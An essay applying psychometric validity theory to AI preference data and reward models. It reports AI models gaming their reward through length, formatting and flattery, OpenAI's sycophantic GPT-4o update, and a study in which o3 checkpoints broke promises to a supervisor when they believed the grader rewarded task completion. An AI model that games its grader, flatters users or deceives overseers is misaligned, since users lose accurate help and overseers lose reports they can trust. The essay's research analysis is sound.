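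Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made the procedure more concrete in 1959. They asked for convergent evidence, that different methods of measuring one attribute agree, and discriminant evidence, that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between measures of at least two attributes, each measured by at least two methods (Lancaster University, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*).

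Suppose crowd workers and subject experts each rate the same 500 AI responses for helpfulness and accuracy. The table gives invented correlations for two possible outcomes.

| Ratings compared | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd "helpful" with expert "helpful" | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Crowd "accurate" with expert "accurate" | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Crowd "helpful" with crowd "accurate" | 0.45 | 0.90 |
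| Expert "helpful" with expert "accurate" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Crowd "helpful" with expert "accurate" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Crowd "accurate" with expert "helpful" | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Outcome A supports treating accuracy and helpfulness as separate constructs. The crowd's accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with the experts' accuracy ratings (0.60) than with anyone's helpfulness ratings (0.45 and 0.30), and the crowd's helpfulness ratings likewise correlate most strongly with the experts' helpfulness ratings. In outcome B, the crowd's two ratings are nearly interchangeable (0.90), and its accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with the experts' helpfulness ratings (0.54) than with their accuracy ratings (0.35). A developer who saw only the crowd's ratings would learn very little about accuracy from the column labeled "accurate".

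Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later described two ways a score can fail. The instrument may cover only part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or something unrelated to the construct may affect the scores (construct-irrelevant variance). Alpha's information section failed in both ways, because it did not measure how well a man could solve an unfamiliar problem and it rewarded men who followed baseball.

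In 2004 the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected that this tradition confuses validity with the evidence for it. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise, which can be explained without a table of correlations. This standard is hard to meet for many useful measures. A company can learn from a customer survey without knowing whether "satisfaction" exists as a single quantity. It is also unclear whether helpfulness exists in Borsboom's sense, since the same answer may help a beginner and bore an expert. But the objection suggests a stronger test than correlations alone, in which researchers change one feature of a response, hold the rest fixed and see whether the ratings change.

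Psychologists have applied this remedy unevenly. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Wijsen and colleagues found only one original article and one book review about validity in the field's leading technical journal between 2000 and 2019. Researchers are still revising Campbell and Fiske's matrix, however. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) proposes a new version because the usual statistical models for it often fail to produce a solution.

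### What annotators are told "helpful" means

Preference datasets differ in how fully they define their labels. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators that a helpful response follows the user's intention and helps solve the user's task, and gave examples, such as writing clearly and not rambling. It described harm as physical, psychological or social injury to people, damage to property, and similar effects. For HH-RLHF in 2022, Anthropic largely let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, in the hope that a variety of views would be worth more than a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons.

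Anthropic's choice not to define helpfulness is defensible if the aim is to learn what people in general find helpful, but it makes the dataset harder to validate because nobody can say which predictions the labels should satisfy. OpenAI's definition has a different weakness, because an annotator can judge whether a response seems to solve the user's task but usually can't see whether it did.

### When separate ratings move together

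Some datasets contain several ratings instead of one choice. For HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in 2024, at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated at about 0.94 with correctness and about 0.5 with coherence.

A correlation of 0.94 means the scores barely distinguish two constructs, but it has at least three possible causes. One is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. He found that officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were correlated more highly, and more evenly, than he thought the real qualities could be. An officer who thought well of a man in general apparently rated him higher on everything. Similarly, an annotator who likes a response may rate it highly for correctness without checking the facts.

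Another cause may be the wording. HelpSteer2 describes correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, so an accurate but incomplete answer loses marks for correctness as well as for helpfulness. The two qualities may also really occur together, because a wrong answer rarely helps anyone and weak models tend to do badly on both.

HelpSteer2's ratings cannot separate these explanations, because a single pool of annotators produced all of them. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the dataset has several traits but only one method. Ratings of a sample of the same responses by experts who checked every fact would add a second method. Thorndike's remedy was to have each quality judged separately, by someone who knew nothing about the person's other qualities. Preference researchers have partly adopted it. Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness in separate conversations,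 and DeepMind's Sparrow project in 2022 asked annotators about one rule at a time. Asking one annotator for all the ratings at once is cheaper, because each response has to be read only once.

### Confident tone and perceived accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, 2023) reports the kind of experiment that Borsboom's objection calls for. The researchers instructed language models to answer more or less assertively. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each response, and the researchers marked a sample themselves for comparison. The crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more when the response sounded confident. Sounding confident doesn't make an answer more accurate, so the effect of tone on accuracy ratings is construct-irrelevant variance.

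The same study also found the other fault Messick described. Factual errors lowered a response's overall score surprisingly little, so an overall preference covered accuracy poorly. A separate accuracy rating did not fully fix this, because confidence distorted that rating too.

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that annotators in datasets used for training were biased against responses that expressed uncertainty. In a separate 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI system. When the system began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. These people were users, not annotators, but the result shows why the bias matters, since the hedging that annotators tended to mark down helped users notice wrong answers.

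Whether annotators favour confident or hedged responses depends partly on their instructions. InstructGPT's annotators, whose instructions asked for humility, seem to have favoured hedging. Either preference makes the labels reward how certain a response sounds, rather than how well its certainty matches the evidence. Training can then amplify the favoured tone, as it does length and flattery.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

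*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how AI researchers treat construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each article, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, the task and score it used, and the evidence offered for its validity.

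| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

When benchmarks defined what they measured, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. They give "harmlessness" as an example and say that alignment benchmarks often have this problem. The 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only about a third compared their benchmark with similar ones, as convergent evidence requires.

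The review is limited evidence about preference data. Only 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings and 17.1% used an AI judge, and the search did not look for training datasets. The reviewers' labels were also only moderately reliable. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the large gap between how often constructs are defined and how often those definitions are tested is unlikely to come from coding errors alone.

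Bean and colleagues recommend remedies that closely match the older ones. Designers should state which aspects of a construct they leave out, to guard against underrepresentation. They should also "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", to guard against irrelevant variance. For example, if a reasoning benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its designers should test separately whether models can follow that format.

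### Are rubrics and specifications a validity argument?

Developers now publish much longer definitions than those in early labelling guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec, public since 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave and which aims should take priority when they conflict. A rubric does something similar for a single task. For a medical question, it might require the response to ask about other medicines, name the symptoms that need urgent care and avoid a firm diagnosis.

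Construct validation starts with a definition of what is being measured. Many preference datasets lacked one, but these documents supply it. A rubric can also weaken the halo effect, because a judge who must decide whether a response names the urgent symptoms is less likely to rely on a general impression of the response.

A definition still needs evidence that the scores match it. The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane describes validation as an argument in which every step from a score to a decision needs support. For a rubric, those steps include showing that judges apply the criteria as written and that the criteria together cover what makes a response good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports failures at both steps. Training judges passed responses that stronger judges failed, and rubrics favoured responses that strong judges rated worse when they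 judged without the rubric. The second failure is underrepresentation in Messick's sense, because the responses met the listed criteria but lacked something the list had left out.

Some developers collect part of the evidence for construct validity. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write the rubrics, and OpenAI compared its AI judge's decisions with physicians'. This supports the claim that the scores reflect the written criteria, but it doesn't show whether patients who receive higher-scoring answers make better decisions.

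A specification also carries a risk seen in the Army tests. If a developer defines a helpful response as whatever satisfies the specification, no finding about users can show that the definition is wrong, just as no result could prove Brigham wrong once he counted adjustment to the test as part of intelligence. Developers can avoid this by stating in advance what would count against the definition. They could ask two teams to write rubrics from the same specification and check whether they rank responses alike, or rewrite responses in a more confident tone and check whether their accuracy scores stay the same. In their ordinary documented practice, AI developers have adopted written definitions of their constructs but have only partly adopted the tests that could prove those definitions wrong.

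## Scoring by prediction alone: empirically keyed tests and reward models

Writing a definition of "helpful" takes effort, and testing it takes more. In the late 1930s, the psychologist Starke Hathaway and the psychiatrist J. C. McKinley at the University of Minnesota built a personality test largely without defining what it measured. They kept a question if psychiatric patients answered it differently from other people, regardless of its content. Psychologists call this method empirical keying, and a reward model learns from people's choices in much the same way.

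### The Minnesota inventory

Earlier questionnaires had relied on their designers' guesses about the answers ill people would give. Pearson's *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF* reports that when researchers checked one of them in 1934, 69% of normal people said they were critical of others, but only 32% of neurotic patients did.

Hathaway and McKinley collected more than 1,000 statements from textbooks, older tests and clinical experience, and cut them to 504. People marked each one true or false. The first scale was for hypochondriasis, an abnormal worry about one's health. To build it, they compared the answers of 50 patients with that diagnosis to those of people without it. They kept an item if the gap between the groups was at least twice its standard error, a gap that chance alone would produce about 5% of the time.

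In a worked example from Pearson, 81% of 262 normal people say they are in good health most of the time, compared with 34% of the 50 patients. That gap is nearly seven standard errors, so the item goes on the scale, and answering "false" earns a point. A statement about having more headaches than most people sounds more like hypochondria than many items that passed, but it fails the test because only 10% of the patients and 4% of the others agree with it. A person's score is the number of items they answer as the patients did.

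The main comparison group was 724 friends and relatives visiting patients at the university's hospitals in Minneapolis. Hathaway and McKinley turned away only people who were under a doctor's care. The typical visitor was about 35, married and white, lived in a small town or the countryside, and had eight years of schooling. EBSCO's *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI)* reports later complaints that this group, mostly of Scandinavian descent, did not represent the United States. The problem affects the scoring key as well as the averages, because an item could be kept for separating patients from rural Minnesotans even if it did not separate them from healthy people in general. Hathaway and McKinley guarded against some of this by adding other comparison groups, such as students and skilled workers, and by dropping items that seemed to reflect marital status or social class.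 They also gave some weight to content, dropping a few items that had nothing to do with hypochondriasis.

The first version of the scale gave high scores to many psychiatric patients who showed no sign of hypochondriasis. Hathaway and McKinley took the 50 highest scorers among these patients, found the items on which they differed from the real hypochondriacs, and subtracted a point for each answer that suggested the patient did not have the disorder. The corrected score separated the groups better in new cases.

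People can also distort their answers, so the inventory gained three scales to detect this. The Lie scale has 15 items about virtues that people admire but rarely have, so someone who claims most of them is probably not being frank. The Infrequency scale has 64 items that nearly all the visitors answered the same way. Many unusual answers suggest exaggeration or carelessness, although some seriously ill people also score high. For the Correction scale, Hathaway and his student Paul Meehl studied 50 hospital patients whose results looked normal despite their diagnoses. They found 22 items that these patients answered differently from the visitors, and later added eight more. Psychologists add a fraction of this score to some other scales to make up for what defensive people hold back.

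### Meehl's defence and its critics

*A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005) calls Meehl's first article, from 1945, an impassioned case for building tests in this strictly empirical way. Earlier designers had taken answers at face value, so if a man said he avoided people, they assumed he did. Meehl treated an answer as behaviour whose meaning researchers had to discover. In the 1934 research, schizophrenic patients were less likely than normal people to say that they crossed the street to avoid meeting someone. A designer who scored that item by its content would have wrongly counted a yes as a sign of schizophrenia. The patients' answers may have been false, but they still helped to identify who was ill.

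This is a good argument against taking answers literally, but it does not show that a scale measures what its name says. A high score on the hypochondriasis scale shows only that someone answers like 50 patients in Minneapolis, and psychologists began calling it "Scale 1" to avoid reading more into the score. Meehl co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, and by 1972 he had concluded that theory should play a part at every stage of building a test.

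According to a lecture from the Personality Project, Edward Helmes and John Reddon criticised the inventory in 1993 for its lack of theory and because its designers had not adequately checked the original scales on fresh samples. Fresh samples matter a great deal for this method because items can pass by luck. If all 504 items were worthless, about 25 would still pass a 5% test. Comparing the patients with several other groups removes some of these items, but not those that passed because of something unusual about the 50 patients, who are the same in every comparison.

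Two studies found very little difference in predictive accuracy between scales built by ignoring content and scales built in other ways. In 1972 Lewis Goldberg compared scales that researchers had built by different methods from the same pool of items. Burisch (1978), in *Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories*, repeated the comparison with 138 students, using other students' ratings of them on 21 traits as the outcome to predict. The theory-based scales were considerably shorter and took much less work to build. We can't conclude much from either study about diagnosing psychiatric patients, but for ordinary traits a designer could have an interpretable scale without giving up accuracy.

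### The same method in a reward model

The steps in fitting a reward model correspond closely to Hathaway and McKinley's.

| | Minnesota inventory | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A person's answers | An AI response |
| Groups compared | Patients and visitors | Preferred and rejected responses |
| What raises the score | Answers more common among patients | Features more common in preferred responses |
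| Usual name for the score | "Hypochondriasis" | "Helpfulness" |

Suppose that annotators chose the longer response in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and that a reward model's only input is which response was longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people choose a response is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its score minus the other response's score. The best fit scores the longer response ln(600/400), or about 0.41, higher than the shorter one, because that difference gives it a 60% chance of being chosen. The fit is the same whether annotators wanted more detail, mistook length for care, or preferred accurate answers that happened to be longer, so we can't distinguish these explanations by prediction alone.

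The key to an empirically keyed test is easier to inspect than a reward model. Hathaway and McKinley could print theirs on a page. A reward model forms its own features, spread over millions or billions of numerical weights, so researchers have to run experiments to work out what it rewards.

A more important difference is how people use the score. A patient usually answers the inventory once, without seeing the key, whereas RLHF repeatedly adjusts a language model to raise its score. A patient treated the same way would retake the inventory thousands of times, see the score each time, and keep every change that raised it. That patient could end up with the highest possible score for hypochondriasis without being unusually worried about their health.

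Even mild selection of this kind inflates scores. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average 2.5 points above the mean, but only half of the gain is quality. Training can inflate scores more, because it can push the language model towards responses unlike any that annotators judged, and the errors on those responses may be much larger.

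### The engineering defence

An engineer could reply that reward models are not personality tests and nobody needs to interpret them. The argument runs as follows.

1. The aim is to build useful models, not to measure people.
2. A score that predicts people's choices produces useful models.
3. Developers therefore don't need to say what the score measures.

The aim is reasonable, and the method often works. For example, annotators strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, a factual claim about what happens when a developer trains on a predictive score.

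### Length, formatting and flattery

In a 2023 study of length in RLHF, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement in reward during training. Replacing the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length reproduced most of the improvement in later evaluations. A score can therefore look successful while measuring very little. The study does not show that users gained much, because the evaluations relied on AI judges, which may also favor long answers.

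Reward models can learn to favor formatting just as easily. Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could give a reward model a marked bias toward features such as lists and bold text by adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of its training data.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues produced something close to a scoring key for preference data, which showed the role of flattery. They had a language model label 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, relevant or well written, and calculated which features predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. In further tests, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. Because agreement does predict choices, a reward model that learns to favor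 it is doing what its designers trained it to do.

### When a rising score stops meaning improvement

Researchers knew early on that training too hard against a reward model could produce worse outputs. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that, as training went on, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the pattern systematically in a 2022 paper. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on data it had labelled, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

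When the researchers picked the best of many responses, the large model's score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen responses are from the original model's usual output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. These models were small by today's standards, and a simulated judge cannot reproduce everything people care about, but the summaries experiment had found the same reversal with real people.

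### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

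The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with several other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the episode does not isolate the effect of the buttons.

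The events before the release bear more directly on the engineering defence. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

Users did like the new version, at least at first, and a reward model that predicted this would have been accurate. To call the release a failure, OpenAI had to appeal to a standard other than what users liked, and it cited its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The engineer's stated aim of a useful model therefore also depends on an undefined construct, usefulness.

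### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that has learned to write long answers is exploiting a feature of the reward. It could also learn to work out what the grader (the process that scores its output) will reward, and produce that instead of what its developers intended. In ordinary training, pursuing a high score and doing what the developers intended usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart.

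Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

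| Share of trials in which the model broke its promise | Believed the grader wanted the task finished | Believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on its prediction of what would score well. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator. They also tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew there too on average, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

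The study, which tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released, shows that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to how it is scored, much as a job applicant might answer a personality test by working out what the employer wants to hear. It does not show that preference data cause this behaviour, because the grader in these documents was an automated marker of code, not a model of human preferences. But a reward model fitted to preferences is also a grader, and predicting choices more accurately would not by itself remove the incentive to attend to the scoring.

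### How well do reward model tests predict usefulness?

RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It shows a reward model two responses and checks whether the better one gets the higher score. By 2025 the leading models scored above 90%, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that gains beyond about 80% did not reliably carry over to other benchmarks.

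*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. For each prompt in these parts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. The sixth part, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring one correct colour over another.

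Scores fell by about 20 points on average. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 94.3 on the original and 75.3 on the successor. Part of the drop comes from the format. If its errors were independent, a model that wins 94.3% of single comparisons would win three in a row only 84% of the time, which could account for about half of this model's drop. The rest of the drop suggests that the new material is also harder.

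Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predicted how well reward models choose answers. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. The engineer's second premise holds up well when the task is to select among ordinary answers.

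The benchmark score predicts results less well in training. The researchers trained the same language model, which began with an average of 54.1 on a set of tasks, separately with each of 17 reward models. Very bad reward models lowered that average, and the worst, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, lowered it to 38.0. But among reward models built from the same family as the language model and trained on similar prompts, one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the average to about 60, as did others that scored in the high 60s. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, came from a different family and raised the average only to 54.5. A reward model needs some ability to tell good answers from bad, but above a modest level a better score did not produce a better language model.

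RewardBench 2 mostly tests for correct answers, because its designers wanted to avoid subjective preferences. It therefore provides little evidence of whether a reward model scores tone, tact or flattery correctly, since these have no answer key.

An engineer can repair the second premise by requiring that a score keep predicting good results after training, and by patching each shortcut they find. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that nobody needs a construct, because someone has to decide which results are good and whether a feature such as length is a shortcut or a merit. Length may be a merit when the request is to explain a contract in detail, and counting the choices it predicts cannot determine whether it is.

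### Which safeguards resemble the distortion scales?

Length control works like the inventory's Correction scale, since it estimates how much a distortion adds to a score and adjusts for it. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers, adopted it in 2024. Yann Dubois and colleagues showed why it was needed by comparing a version of GPT-4 with itself. The model beat its own normal answers 64% of the time when told to be verbose and 23% of the time when told to be concise. After length control, the figures were 52% and 42%. Meehl and Hathaway had warned that a correction sized for psychiatric inpatients might be wrong for other people. A length correction has the same weakness, because it can penalise long answers to questions that need them.

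The penalty that keeps a language model close to its earlier behaviour resembles the Infrequency scale. Both treat unusual answers as suspect without identifying what is wrong with them. As a result, the scale also flags patients with rare but real symptoms, and the penalty also discourages responses that are unusual because they are better. In Gao's reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve real quality for a given amount of change in the model.

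An adversarial test pair contains an attractive wrong answer and a plain correct one. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, includes many such pairs. When style favoured the wrong answer, leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Developers can also train on such failures. Liu and colleagues repeatedly looked for human-labelled pairs that their reward model got wrong, then collected labels for similar pairs. Hathaway and McKinley similarly studied the 50 patients whom their first scale had wrongly marked as hypochondriacs.

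These test pairs do less than the Lie scale, which checks every person who takes the inventory. They check the reward model before use, and only for tricks that somebody has thought of, so they cannot flag an individual response that earned its high score during training through a new trick. The belief-changing method of Højmark and colleagues can reveal a model that is tailoring its behavior to the grader, but it requires training extra copies of the model and is still a research tool.

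Developers have partly adopted the inventory's safeguards. Penalties for drifting too far from the starting model are standard in RLHF, and several benchmarks now test or correct for length and style. Checks for sycophancy came later. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process only after withdrawing that month's update.

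## Whether there is a stable preference to record

A reward model learns to predict annotators' choices, which helps only if those choices express preferences. Survey researchers found long ago that people will answer almost any question, even if they have no view on it. A single recorded choice can come about in at least four ways.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they surveyed in Cincinnati gave an opinion on repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. Far fewer did when first asked whether they had an opinion. *The Washington Post* repeated the question in 1995, and 43% answered it. More answered when told that President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress wanted the act repealed, presumably because this gave them a basis for choosing an answer.

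A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. One participant in the PRISM project rated a chatbot's offer to drop the subject of slavery 90 out of 100 one time and 59 the other. The offer can seem tactful or evasive, depending on what the rater thinks of first.

An effect of the instrument is a change in people's answers caused by the wording, layout or order of the questions. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of one group of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said that it should forbid them.

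A settled preference stays the same despite delay, rewording and reordering. In 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned after two years and reread what they had written about how AI should behave. *PRISM-X* reports that 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence than a blind retest would give, because people may be inclined to endorse their own words.

The recorded label looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same person again or ask in a different way.

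### Converse's panel and Achen's reply

The political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in a 1964 essay that, on a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

One survey question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else was in effect answering at random, even though interviewers had told people that nobody was expected to have a view on everything.

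Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the fault might lie in the questions. If everyone has a fixed opinion but vague wording makes some answers wrong, answers will also be unstable, and the instability will not grow with time. Suppose 65% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question in two interviews. This fits Converse's model if 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% toss coins, and it fits Achen's equally well if each answer has a 23% chance of being wrong. Both models also predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in three interviews. Over eight interviews, Converse's model predicts 31% and Achen's predicts 13%.

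Achen also found that the errors had little to do with a person's education or interest in politics, which suggested that the questions were the source. Critics objected that his method counts nearly all unexplained change as error, so it could hardly detect unstable opinions. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged people's answers to many questions on the same issue and found the averages much more stable than single answers, which partly supports Achen.

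If Achen's explanation holds, a developer collecting preference labels should write clearer questions or ask several, but better questions won't help if Converse's holds, because many annotators would have no stable preference to report.

### Preferences that depend on how people are asked

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. One gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets' average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

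Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they chose the safer bet. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when naming a price and to the odds when choosing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but replicated it.

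Most of these people reversed their preference in the same direction, so they were not answering at random. But there is no more reason to treat one answer as the real preference than the other. An average over thousands of people would be very precise, but it would still depend on whether the researcher had asked for a price or a choice.

John Zaller's account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) falls between Converse's and Achen's. He argued that people carry many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from the few that come to mind. Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against, and answers from one drawn at random each time. That person supports the policy 60% of the time but gives the same answer in two interviews only 52% of the time, so their answers can look almost random even though they lean towards the policy.

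Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, accept the point. They write that an annotator who prefers response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object to training on answers that reflect no preference, or that change with wording or order.

### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate chatbot responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

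Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. The threshold was lower for PluriHarms because nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

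| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

Neither dataset gives a reliable rate of unstable preference. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the rest a person may have noticed a real difference between the responses. A robustness check in the same paper includes 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this check has so many more pairs, but it probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently. The 56% for the median annotator is close to the 55% and may have the same problem.

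The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these seven differ in how harmful they are. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks the same about teenagers. A rater who scores these two prompts 15 points apart may be correctly judging a real difference in harm.

The prompts in each of the other three pairs make the same request in different words, so these pairs provide the best evidence. Across 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Wording also affected the group's average rating, which was 80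 for the first of these prompts and 65 for the second.

### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the inconsistent PRISM pairs to those in which the person, prompt, response and AI model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with ratings 15 to 90 points apart. They classified each case by its content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

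| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Effect of the instrument | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but not fully formed preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

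Non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, not of all labels. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the table leaves out anyone who rated a repeated greeting the same way each time.

The classification also relies on the researchers' own judgement. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, came out as non-attitudes, and the researchers present this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they had decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so the result follows largely from the method.

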